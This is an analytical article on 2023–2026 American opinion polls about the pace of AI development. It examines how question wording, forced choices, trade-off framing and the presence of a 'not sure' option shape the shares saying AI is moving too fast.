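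### How few people chose "faster"

These polls differ on whether most people want a slowdown, but their results on acceleration are much more consistent. The table orders them by the share of respondents who chose the faster answer.

| Poll | What the faster answer was | Chose it | Chose the slower or more cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, mid-2023 | AI development is too slow | 2.5% | 49% |
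| Public First, March 2023 | Accelerate development | 11% | 33% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 66% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | The speed-up side of a seven-point scale | 24% | 47% |
| Kacholia for Data for Progress, March 2023 | A message against slowing down | 35% | 56% |
| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | Stay at the frontier rather than risk China leading | 43% | 35% |

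In the questions that produced the two largest shares, people could choose the faster answer without wanting AI to speed up. The 35% agreed only that AI shouldn't slow down, and many of the 43% may have cared more about China than about the pace of AI. Even the 24% includes about 10% who chose an answer just one step from the midpoint, after reading that faster development would make their lives better.

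When polls offered faster AI development as an answer, without mentioning a rival country or listing AI's benefits, no more than about a fifth of respondents chose it. Public First's 2023 poll was the least favourable to a slowdown, yet three times as many of its respondents wanted to slow AI down as wanted to accelerate it.

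## Choosing between care and speed: Axios Harris, Gallup and Fox News in 2025

In three 2025 polls, 77% to 80% of Americans preferred careful AI development to fast development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to keep its safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. In a December Fox News poll (2025), 80% preferred careful development to a rapid advance that would keep the United States ahead of China.

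All three pollsters used trade-off questions, and their majorities are among the largest in any poll on the pace of AI. Six weeks after the December poll, Fox's pollsters asked voters about pace without a trade-off, and only 60% chose the slower option.

### Axios Harris: slowly and right, or quickly with mistakes

The Axios Harris Poll 100 is a yearly survey in which the Harris Poll ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America for the news site Axios. In May 2025, Harris also asked how companies should develop AI. The sample was 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Asked to choose between two approaches, 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly and reach breakthroughs sooner, even if they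 made mistakes along the way.

Those shares add up to 100%, so this was a forced choice. Many respondents may have been content with the current pace or had no view, since 55% of Public First's sample gave one of those answers in March 2023.

People without a firm view probably leaned towards the slow answer, because "get it right" is hard to turn down. A pollster might similarly ask homeowners whether builders should work slowly and get the house right the first time, or work quickly and make some mistakes. Most homeowners, including many who think builders already take too long, would surely choose the slow builder because they want a sound house.

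The Harris question also paired going slowly with getting AI right, so it offered no suitable answer to people who think companies find faults soonest by releasing early versions and correcting them.

Each answer in the Harris question included a drawback as well as a benefit. More than three quarters of respondents chose slower development even though it meant later breakthroughs, which could include new medicines. The question didn't specify how much later, so the delay could have been six months or twenty years. Support would presumably be much lower for twenty years.

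The question was also about companies, not government, so the 77% doesn't measure support for a policy. A voter who dislikes regulation can want companies to take more care without wanting a law that requires it.

News reports claimed more than the question measured. AURN News ran a headline about AI "advancing too quickly", which Harris hadn't asked about. Axios wrote that the public "would be happy to hit the brakes", and suggested that people had learned from smartphones and social media how hard it is to correct early mistakes once a technology is established. That may be true of some respondents, but people might well give the same answer about cars or kitchen appliances, where they have had no such experience. Harris could have tested this by asking the same question about another technology.

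A majority of every generation chose the slow answer, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers. There seems to be no later figure for this question, as the Axios (2026) report on the following year's survey covers trust in AI companies and fears about careers but doesn't give one.

### Gallup: keeping the rules even if AI develops more slowly

Gallup asked its question in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*).

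Vigers and Lall report that respondents chose between two priorities for the government. Most (80%) wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that means developing AI more slowly. Another 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules, and 11% weren't sure.

People who chose the rules in this question had to accept slower development, but they didn't have to want it. Similarly, a patient who thinks regulators should test new drugs, even if that delays them, would still prefer the testing to be quick.

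Other answers in the survey suggest that many of the 80% did not oppose progress in AI. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must have held both views. According to Uchida, 40% supported more government funding for AI research, which would presumably speed AI up. At least 20% of adults must therefore have wanted both the extra funding and the rules, even if the rules slowed development. Some of the 80% surely do want AI to slow down, but Gallup's question did not measure how many.

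The word "maintain" probably also raised support for the careful option. It implies that rules already exist and that the government would have to remove some of them to go faster. People are often reluctant to give up a protection they believe they have, even one they would never have campaigned for. "Data security" may have raised support too, because a respondent worried about leaks of her medical records could choose the rules without having any opinion on how fast laboratories should build new systems.

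A different question in the same survey gives some support for this. When Gallup asked about policies towards AI, 17% supported reducing regulation, almost twice the 9% who chose speed with fewer rules. So at least 8% of adults supported less regulation but didn't choose speed when the rules in question were about safety and data security. Vigers and Lall also report that 97% thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind, so at least two-thirds of the 9% wanted some rules.

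Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. It is easy to support rules in general, but any particular rule has its own drawbacks and opponents, so support for a specific rule that delayed a specific product could be well below 80%.

The survey is still strong evidence that few Americans would trade safety rules for speed. SCSP's interest is in American competitiveness, so it had no obvious reason to want a large majority for slower development. Respondents could answer "not sure", and only 11% did. Support for the rules wasn't limited to people who distrust AI, since 30% of those who favoured them trusted it somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed.

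Gallup and SCSP ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. Gallup's summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers use of AI, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new result for the trade-off question, so the 80% is best treated as a figure for spring 2025. Gallup reports that trust in AI is low and largely unchanged, and that optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy has fallen. Neither finding suggests that people had become more eager to give up rules for speed.

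### Fox News: careful development or a lead over China

Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, run the Fox News poll together. From 12 to 15 December 2025, they surveyed 1,001 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. Of these, 746 spoke to an interviewer by telephone and 255 answered online through a link in a text message. The margin of error was 3 points.

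Asked what should be the "top priority for U.S. policy" on AI development, 80% of voters chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". The pollsters varied the order of the two answers, so neither gained from always coming first. Only 1% said they didn't know, presumably because the interviewers didn't offer that as an answer.

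Neither answer contains the word "slow". Fox's own report on the poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), uses it in the headline and describes those on the careful side as supporting "a slower pace". Careful development may well be slower, but a respondent can prefer it without asking for a slower pace, just as an airline passenger can put careful inspections first without asking for fewer routes.

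Because Fox asked for a top priority, voters who cared about both the risks at home and the lead over China had to rank them. The 80% therefore combines voters who think the risks matter slightly more with voters who want AI companies to stop racing altogether.

It is also unclear who the careful voters wanted to act. Just before this question, Fox asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress, and another 11% said nobody should regulate AI. At least 19% of all voters wanted careful development but either trusted the industry most to regulate AI or wanted no regulation, even if everyone who didn't choose careful development gave one of those two answers.

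In May 2026 Fox asked a question that resembles the December one but doesn't mention speed or China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% of 1,002 registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public first and 19% thought it should put promoting innovation first, the same split as in December. The simpler explanation is that about four in five voters will choose protection over progress in AI whenever a pollster sets the two against each other, in which case the December result had little to do with pace or China. The alternative is that opinion shifted between the two polls in a way that happened to hide the effect of the new wording.

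### Comparing the three majorities

The three headline figures are within 3 points of one another, but the polls agree less closely than that because Gallup let people say they weren't sure. The last column of the table leaves out everyone without an opinion.

| Poll | Careful answer | Fast answer | Careful | Fast | Careful, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Companies go slowly and get AI right, and breakthroughs may come later | Companies go quickly and make some mistakes | 77% | 23% | 77% |
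| Vigers and Lall, April and May 2025 | Government keeps safety and data security rules, and AI may develop more slowly | Government develops AI as quickly as possible, with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Policy puts careful development and risks at home first | Policy puts rapid advancement and a lead over China first | 80% | 19% | 81% |

On this basis, support for the careful side was 13 points higher in the Gallup poll than in the Axios Harris poll, although both pollsters surveyed adults in the same spring. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the samples were large enough to limit it to about 2 points in each poll before weighting.

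The wording of the answer options probably explains much of why more people chose speed in the Axios Harris poll than in the Gallup poll. In the Axios Harris poll, people who chose speed had to accept "mistakes", which could mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to a disaster. In the Gallup poll, they had to accept weaker rules on safety and data security.

### How much the trade-off wording adds

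Fox asked directly about the pace of AI use in its next poll on AI, from 23 to 26 January 2026. The same two firms surveyed 1,005 registered voters with the same methods, again with a margin of error of 3 points. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 6 in 10 thought the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, about 3 in 10 thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 33% for the right pace and 59% for "too quickly", a point less than the 60% in Fox News' own summary.

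These two polls are the best available pair for judging the effect of trade-off wording, because they share the same pollsters, population and method and were only six weeks apart. Support for the slower or more careful side was 20 points higher with the trade-off question. The margin of sampling error for that difference is about 4 points before allowing for weighting, which gives a range of roughly 16 to 24 points.

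It would be a mistake to conclude that the mention of risks persuaded 20% of voters. The January question also had a middle option, which Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, quotes as "about the right pace". The December question had none. This alone could account for the whole difference:

| Fox News poll | Slower or careful side | Middle option | Faster side | Lead of the slower side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
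| January 2026, plain question | 60% | 33% | 6% | 54 points |
| December 2025, trade-off question | 80% | not offered | 19% | 61 points |

The slower side was 20 points higher in December than in January, and the faster side was 13 points higher. These gains add up to 33 points, exactly the share who chose the middle option in January. The results are therefore consistent with nobody changing sides. In that case, the voters who were content with the pace would have split about 3 to 2 for care when they had to choose between care and speed in December.

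The slower side's lead was only 7 points larger on the trade-off question. The margin of error for that change, using the formula for the gap between two answers, is about 6 points before accounting for weighting, which usually increases it. The trade-off wording may therefore not have increased the lead.

AIPI's forced-choice question of May 2024 gave no reasons for either answer, yet 83% chose "slower", close to Fox's 80%. The polls differ in other ways, so the match could be partly luck. Still, a pollster can evidently get a majority of about 80% without mentioning safety, just by leaving out the middle option.

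The wording of Fox's December question may instead have moved many voters in opposite directions, with the effects roughly cancelling out. The careful answer used an attractive word and mentioned risks, while the rapid answer mentioned China. In January, voters who picked a side chose "too quickly" over "too slowly" by 10 to 1. If the third who were content with the pace had split the same way, the careful side would have reached about 90% in December. It got only 80%, which could mean that the thought of losing to China held some voters back. But people who are content with the present pace are unlikely to be as lopsided as those who think it is wrong, so 90% is probably too high a figure to expect.

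Without a test of the different wordings on a single sample, the two polls can show at most that the trade-off wording as a whole, including its lack of a middle option, adds about 20 points to the slower side's share and much less to its lead.

### "Use" and "development"

The Fox results are also harder to compare because Fox asked about the development of AI in December and about its use in January. Most voters encounter AI through its use, such as when an employer brings in a new system or a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot. A nurse might think her hospital is adopting AI much too quickly but hope that researchers soon develop a better way to detect cancer. She would answer "too quickly" in January but might choose either side in December. Someone else might find chatbots harmless but worry about what companies are building.

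The age pattern also differed between the two questions. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose the careful option, while in January the older group was more likely to answer "too quickly". The age groups in these samples are small, so this could be chance. But it is also consistent with younger voters worrying about where AI is heading and older voters being more bothered by its arrival in daily life.

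The word "use" doesn't seem to have changed the overall figure much. A month later, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults gave that answer to a question about AI "advancing", although Pew also let people say they weren't sure.

Reports on the January poll often left out the distinction. Fox News summarised the result as 60% thinking that AI is "advancing too quickly". RealClearPolling went further and wrote that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Fox had asked separately about the speed of AI's use and about confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, which 63% lacked. Based on those two figures, as few as 23% of voters may have given both answers, and even they may not have seen one as the reason for the other.

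### When the careful answer has a price

In its December poll, Fox mentioned a lead over other countries in the answer favoring rapid AI development, but did not tell voters that choosing careful development would mean losing that lead. Voters could therefore choose careful development while assuming that the United States would stay ahead of China anyway.

Support for careful development can be much lower when the question mentions a downside. In Public First's May 2024 question, where responsible development might mean China takes the lead, 35% chose the careful side, 45 points lower than in the Fox poll. The "don't know" answers explain some of the gap, and the polls were 19 months apart, but the stated downside is probably the main reason.

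Gallup's 2025 survey contains a cleaner test of how a rival affects opinion, though on a different subject, the development of autonomous weapons that use AI. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% were in favour of developing these weapons and 48% were against. When people considered that other nations might develop them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Because the answers come from the same survey, a difference between samples can't explain the 14-point rise in support.

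If Gallup had told respondents that other countries would press ahead while America kept its rules, support for keeping them would probably have been below 80%. A drop as large as the one for weapons would leave it at 66%, still a large majority. The drop could be smaller, because a rival's weapons are a more direct threat than its chatbots. It could also be larger, because voters who think of AI as a race might see any delay as a defeat.

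The high figures also come from questions that present care as possible. Respondents didn't have to consider whether anyone could slow AI down, or what it would take. Public First (2025) found Americans of both parties torn over whether slowing AI development was possible and whether it would be worth doing. It also found less enthusiasm than before for introducing specific policies immediately. Someone with all of these doubts could still have chosen getting it right in the Harris poll, keeping the rules in the Gallup poll and putting careful development first in the Fox News poll.

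## Random-sample polls of 2026: Pew and AP-NORC

Two polls of randomly recruited Americans found almost the same majority in 2026. In February, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI is advancing too quickly. In September, 64% told the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institution NORC at the University of Chicago, that it is developing too fast. Both pollsters offered a middle option, and neither attached a benefit or drawback to any answer, so these majorities can't come from the forced choices and trade-offs that probably helped produce the 80% figures of 2025.

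### Recruitment and sponsors

AP-NORC draws its respondents from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for its July poll, NORC recruits the panel by picking homes at random from a list that covers about 97% of the household population, then contacting the people there by post, email, telephone or in person. For each poll, it draws a random set of panel members. Most answer online, but 53 of the 1,165 respondents in July answered by telephone, and everyone could choose between English and Spanish.

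About 25% of the households NORC sampled joined its AmeriSpeak panel, and about 30% of the members drawn for the July survey completed it, for a combined response rate of 7.4%. NORC weights the answers by traits such as age, education and 2024 vote, but this can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answer surveys and people with the same traits who don't. For instance, people who are uneasy with technology may be less willing to join a mostly online panel, in which case the true share answering "too fast" would be somewhat higher. Strong feelings about AI probably had little effect on who took part, since AmeriSpeak is a general panel and its monthly survey covers several clients' topics.

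Only a large error could remove either majority. In Pew's 2023 comparison with official figures, probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average. Pew's 63% would have to be 13 points too high, five times that average, for the true figure to be 50%. That average is only a rough guide to errors on opinion questions.

Neither sponsor campaigns on AI policy. According to *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), Pew takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from The Pew Charitable Trusts. AP and NORC paid for the September poll themselves. A news agency benefits from a striking result, but public support for faster AI would have been striking too.

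Pew also had the larger sample, 5,119 adults against AP-NORC's 2,140, and weighting reduced its effective size by a smaller proportion. Pew's margin of error of ±1.6 points corresponds to about 3,750 unweighted interviews, and AP-NORC's ±2.9 points to about 1,140. AP-NORC (2026) lists 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans in the September sample, counting people who lean towards a party. Democrats were more likely to answer "too fast", so without weighting the poll would probably have overstated that share. Weighting by the 2024 vote, which NORC did in July, should remove most of this imbalance.

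### Pew's question and the ones around it

Pew Research Center asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered four answers:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% |
| Too slowly | 2% |
| At about the right pace | 19% |
| Not sure | 16% |

Pew varied which of "too quickly" and "too slowly" came first, but "at about the right pace" always came third and "not sure" last. People in a hurry tend to choose answers near the top of a screen, so the fixed order may have slightly reduced support for "at about the right pace". The effect can't have been large, since "too slowly" was always in the top two and got only 2%.

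The pace question is the sixth in Pew's topline, after questions on how much people had heard about AI, what kind of AI first came to mind, how often they interacted with it, and how it would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. The last two could have made people more pessimistic about AI, since 40% expected a negative effect on society and only 16% a positive one. But Pew offered equal numbers of positive and negative answers and didn't mention any particular harm. Pew asked about the security of personal information, which 71% expected AI to make worse, after the pace question, so that question can't have influenced the answers on pace. AIPI's respondents in May 2024, by contrast, had just read statements about fearing AI and distrusting technology executives.

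Many of the people who answered "too quickly" weren't pessimists about AI in general. Even if everyone who expected AI to have a negative effect on society answered "too quickly", another 23% of adults gave that answer without expecting one.

What respondents thought was advancing is less clear. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or something from science fiction, and 7% named images and videos. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks on their own and that worry many researchers most. So the 63% were probably judging, in large part, chatbots and the AI people meet online. Some respondents must also have been thinking of research progress, but Pew didn't ask them to separate the two.

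*Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), rounds the result up to "about two-thirds". This is slightly generous, since 63% is a little closer to three-fifths and the margin of error only reaches up to 64.6%. Where Pew has asked a question before, as with confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, its topline lists the old results next to the new ones. For the pace question it lists only February 2026, so Pew's data can't show whether more people think AI is advancing too quickly than did a year or two earlier.

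Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same spring, reports that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't show that they thought it was developing too fast, since people can be pleased by unexpectedly fast progress.

### AP-NORC's question about AI in the United States

AP-NORC interviewed respondents from 24 to 28 September, while leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) says the question was about AI technology "in the U.S." and reports that 64% answered too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter about the right pace. The AP's own story, published by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), quotes the answers as "too fast", "too slow" and "about right", with 27% choosing "about right".

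These shares add up to 99%, which leaves about 1% who gave no answer. In Pew's poll 16% were unsure, so AP-NORC almost certainly did not offer "not sure" as an ordinary option. On other questions in the same September survey, such as whether the country was heading in the right direction, fewer than 0.5% answered "don't know" and about 1% skipped the question.

As in Pew's poll, people who answered "too fast" weren't necessarily hostile to the technology. About half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, so at least one adult in seven must have held that view while also thinking that AI was developing too fast. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, but only 8% thought American AI was developing too slowly. Most of this group evidently don't think the United States needs to go faster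 to win that competition.

### Why the other answers differ

The two designs are similar in most respects, and the differences are easier to see side by side.

| | Pew Research Center | Labow for AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17 to 23 February 2026 | 24 to 28 September 2026 |
| Sample | 5,119 adults, ±1.6 points | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points |
| Panel | American Trends Panel, random recruitment | AmeriSpeak, random recruitment |
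| Interviews | Mostly online, some by telephone | Online and by telephone |
| Subject | AI "advancing", no country named | AI technology developing in the United States |
| "Not sure" | Offered | Apparently not offered |
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Unsure or no answer | 16% | about 1% |

The 1-point difference between the two polls in "too fast" is well within its margin of error of about 3 points. The other differences are too large to be chance. "About right" was 8 points higher in the AP-NORC poll, with a margin of about 3 points, and "too slow" was 6 points higher, with a margin of less than 2.

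An obvious explanation is that people who would have told Pew they were undecided had to choose an answer in AP-NORC's poll. About 15 of Pew's 16 undecided percentage points would have had to go to the three substantive answers. The table shows what AP-NORC should have found for different splits of the undecided, if opinion was the same in both months.

| How Pew's undecided people might have chosen | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
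|---|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as everyone else | 74% | 22% | 2% |
| A third for each answer | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| All for "about right" | 63% | 34% | 2% |
| AP-NORC's actual result | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The first row is clearly wrong. If undecided people had the same views as everyone else, about 74% would have told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, 10 points more than did. The third row matches the poll on "too fast" but not on the other two answers. The second row, in which undecided people choose more or less at random, as people with no opinion might, is the closest. Its "too fast" figure is still 4 points too high, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce.

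To match AP-NORC's result exactly, 1 of the 15 points would have to go to "too fast", 8 to "about right" and 6 to "too slow". People without an opinion could plausibly call the pace about right, because that answer commits them to very little. It's less plausible that 6 points would go to "too slow", which is three times the share that chose it when Pew offered a "not sure" option. So AP-NORC's lack of a "not sure" option can explain most of the difference in "about right", but probably not all of the difference in "too slow".

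The phrase "in the U.S." may explain some of the rest. It invites a comparison with other countries, and a respondent who worries about China could answer "too slow" even if she finds the worldwide pace alarming. Pew's wording doesn't suggest a race. Only a small minority would have to think this way to raise the "too slow" share from 2% to 4% or 5%.

The seven months between the polls could also matter. People heard a great deal about AI over the summer of 2026, and some who were unsure in February may have made up their minds by September, in either direction. Fortune reports that President Trump had opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and this may have led some of his supporters to say AI was moving too slowly.

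But the summer's news is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because a Fox News poll of randomly chosen voters in January 2026, before any of that news, had a similar pattern to AP-NORC's. About a third picked the middle option, 6% answered "too slowly" and almost nobody was undecided. The last two figures are much closer to AP-NORC's in September than to Pew's in February.

The 2023 AIMS survey, which offered "not sure" as Pew did, also fits this pattern, with 2.5% of respondents saying development was too slow. Across these four polls, 2% to 3% of respondents chose "too slow" when they could say they weren't sure, and 6% to 8% did when almost nobody said so. Four polls are few, and the Fox and AP-NORC questions both mentioned the United States, so these polls can't separate the effect of mentioning the country from the effect of the answer options. A pollster could separate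 them by splitting one sample randomly into quarters and asking each a different version of the question, with or without the country and with or without "not sure".

The "too fast" share was hardly higher in the polls where almost nobody was undecided, so Pew's undecided respondents don't seem to be a source of much extra support for the slower side. Excluding them raises Pew's "too quickly" share to 75%, but this is a misleading guide to how people answer when they have to decide, because the same calculation for AP-NORC gives 65%.

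Ratios are even less reliable. "Too quickly" outnumbered "too slowly" by about 30 to 1 in Pew's poll and by 8 to 1 in AP-NORC's. A reader comparing only these ratios would conclude that opinion had moved sharply towards faster AI between February and September, although the share answering "too fast" was practically the same.

The match between 63% and 64% is also weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. If removing "not sure" added 5 points to "too fast", as in the second row of the table, underlying support must have fallen by about 4 points for AP-NORC to get 64%, but if it added nothing, support didn't change. The polls are also consistent with a small rise in support, if mentioning the United States led some people away from "too fast". In all three cases, more than half of American adults thought in both months that AI was moving too fast.

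## The Economist/YouGov polls of 2026

In the regular poll that YouGov runs with the British magazine *The Economist*, 71% of American citizens said in early May 2026 that AI was moving too fast. The figure was 65% three weeks later and 63% in late July. A change in the answer options could account for the whole drop, because the early May poll gave people no way to say that they were unsure and the poll three weeks later did.

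The Economist/YouGov polls are a better guide to the effect of a "not sure" answer than the Pew and AP-NORC polls, because they had the same pollster, panel and population, and the first two were three weeks apart. The Pew and AP-NORC polls used different panels and were seven months apart.

### The three readings

| | 9 to 11 May | 29 May to 1 June | 25 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,549 adult citizens | 1,604 adult citizens | 1,559 adult citizens |
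| Margin of error | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points | ±3.3 points |
| Question | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Apparently the same as in June |
| Too fast | 71% | 65% | 63% |
| Right pace | 27% | 22% | 24% |
| Too slow | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Don't know | Not offered | 12% | 11% gave none of the three answers |

The toplines for the first poll, in early May, list three answers, which add up to 100% (YouGov, 2026). Those for the second poll, which ended on 1 June, list the same three answers in slightly different words, plus "don't know" (YouGov, 2026).

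YouGov very probably asked the same question in July as in June, with "don't know" as an option. The July summary (YouGov, 2026) gives only the shares for the three other answers, which leave 11% of the sample unaccounted for, close to the 12% who didn't know in June. The summary also uses the same phrases as in June, "too quickly" and "about the right pace".

The samples should be comparable. For the July poll, YouGov drew a random set of people from the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and chose volunteers from its opt-in panel to resemble them. It then weighted the answers by traits such as age, education and past vote, and by the party respondents had named around the November 2024 election. Because that party target is fixed, the mix of parties shouldn't cause much change in the results between polls. YouGov used nearly the same method in 2024, so it presumably did in May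 2026.

The volunteers may still differ from everyone else, but the resulting error should be about the same size in each poll, so it affects the measured level of support much more than the measured change.

### Where the 6 points went

Chance does not explain the fall from 71% to 65% very well, because the 6-point drop is slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference between those two polls, which is about 5 points. The 8-point fall between early May and July is further outside the margin. The 2-point fall between June and July is well within it.

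A change of mind does not explain the fall in "too fast" well either. Most people who stopped thinking that AI was moving too fast would presumably say that the pace is about right, but the "right pace" share also fell, by 5 points, and "too slow" fell by 1. Only "don't know" gained, and it was not an option in early May.

Some people in the early May sample would certainly have answered "not sure" to the question on pace if YouGov had offered that option. Three questions later, YouGov did offer it when asking whether respondents were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, and 24% chose it. That figure probably overestimates how many had no view on pace, because the optimism question had no middle option and people who expected a mixture of good and bad may also have chosen "not sure". June's 12% is a better estimate.

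The share of people who are undecided also varies between questions about AI. In a separate survey of 1,099 citizens from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 7% weren't sure how much AI would affect society, while 30% weren't sure whether the federal government should block state laws on AI. The share depends on how hard the question is and how much people have heard about the issue. By that standard, people find it fairly easy to form an opinion on the pace of AI.

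### Differences in wording

YouGov changed both the question and the answer options. Its article on the June poll mentions the earlier 71% and reasonably calls the question behind it "similar", but three differences could matter.

In early May, YouGov asked people how they *felt* about the pace of AI development, and in June what they *thought* about it. Asking about feelings may bring out a general unease about AI, which people would naturally express by answering "too fast". This could have raised the early May figure a little.

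The June question mentions only "too quickly" and "too slowly", so respondents had to find the middle option in the list of answers. This probably reduced support for the middle option somewhat, particularly among respondents who were hurrying. The early May question mentions neither side.

The middle option was also milder in June, when the pace only had to be "about" right, which should have made it easier to choose. The second and third differences should have had opposite effects and the first is slight, so the wording may not have made much difference overall, but the two polls aren't enough to rule out a larger effect.

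Question order is less of a worry. In early May the pace question was the first on AI, following several on immigration and one on affirmative action. In June it came second, after a question on whether AI currently thinks and reasons better or worse than humans, to which 43% answered "worse". Having just given that answer, a few people may have felt less alarmed by AI's progress. YouGov also asked in June whether everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, but this came after the pace question, so it can't have led anyone to answer "too quickly".

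Most people who answered "too fast" evidently did not mean that AI will end in disaster. Only 22% agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, so at least 43% of citizens thought AI was advancing too quickly without accepting that claim. In the early May poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact, so at least 20% answered "too fast" without being pessimistic.

### Leaving out the undecided

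One way to compare a poll that offers "don't know" with one that doesn't is to calculate the shares only among people who gave a substantive answer:

recalculated share = too fast / (too fast + right pace + too slow)

The early May figure stays the same because the three answers already add up to 100%. The June figure becomes 65/(65 + 22 + 1), or about 74%, and the July figure becomes 63/(63 + 24 + 2), or about 71%.

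After recalculation, the published series of 71%, 65% and 63% becomes 71%, 74% and 71%. The series no longer declines, and the increase in June is well within sampling error. The recalculated "right pace" share is 27% in early May, 25% in June and 27% in July. The first and last polls match to the nearest percentage point on all three answers.

An exact match like that is partly luck, since sampling error alone would normally produce a difference of a few points. The match also depends on leaving out undecided respondents, which gives the same result as assuming that they would split in the same proportions as everyone else if they had to choose. In June, that means about 9 of the 12 undecided points would go to "too fast" and 3 to "right pace".

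### Why the assumption may be wrong

If undecided people have to answer, some will probably choose "the right pace" because it seems safe. Others may answer "too fast" because they keep hearing worrying things about AI. It isn't obvious which group is larger.

The first two YouGov polls hint at how undecided people would otherwise have answered. If opinion didn't change in the three weeks between them and the wording had no effect, the 12 points of "don't know" must have come from the answers that lost share: 6 from "too fast", 5 from "right pace" and 1 from "too slow". On that reading, only half of the undecided would have chosen "too fast", compared with nearly three quarters of everyone else, and they would have leaned more towards "right pace". But each of these differences has a margin of error of several points, so the true share choosing "too fast" could easily have been a third or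 three quarters.

Independents' answers provide another hint. YouGov reports that 59% of them said "too quickly" in June and 19% said "about the right pace", leaving 22% who said "don't know" or, in a few cases, "too slowly". That remainder was 9% among Democrats and 6% among Republicans. If about 1% of Independents said "too slowly", excluding the "don't know" answers raises their "too quickly" share to about 75%. Yet in early May, when "don't know" wasn't an option, only 69% of Independents said "too fast", according to YouGov's article on that poll.

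For Democrats and Republicans, by contrast, the same calculation comes within about 2 points of the early May result. It overshoots in the one group with many undecided people, as it would if the undecided were less inclined than others to say "too fast". But the 6-point gap could be chance, because a group with a third of the sample has a margin of error of about 6 points in each poll.

Outside YouGov the assumption looks worse, since it overshot by about 10 points as a way of getting from Pew's result to AP-NORC's.

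The recalculation would be exactly right if everyone who was undecided had skipped the early May question. YouGov appears to leave skipped answers out of its percentages. In a March 2024 survey of 1,073 citizens, YouGov (2024) based the results for one item on 1,072 people. If the undecided did skip the early May question, the 71% was already a share of those with an opinion, and dividing the later results in the same way makes them comparable. Some undecided people may have skipped it, but probably not all of them, because most online respondents probably just choose an answer and move on.

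### What survives without the assumption

A cruder calculation requires no guess about how the undecided would split, because it covers every possibility from none of them choosing "too fast" to all of them choosing it.

| Poll | Published "too fast" | Recalculated | If no undecided people chose it | If all of them did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 May | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 29 May to 1 June | 65% | 74% | 65% | 77% |
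| 25 to 27 July | 63% | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The early May figure lies inside the range for both later polls, so the three readings can't establish whether support fell or held steady. If a third of the undecided respondents would have said "too fast", the comparable figures are 71%, 69% and 67%, a slow decline. If they would have split like the other respondents, support rose and then fell by the same amount. No change in either case is larger than the margin of error of about 5 points.

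A drop in support in July would clearly exceed sampling error only if fewer than about 3 of the 11 percentage points of undecided respondents had gone to "too fast". Fewer than 30% of the undecided would then share a view that about 70% of other citizens hold. This is possible, but nothing in the YouGov results suggests a difference that large.

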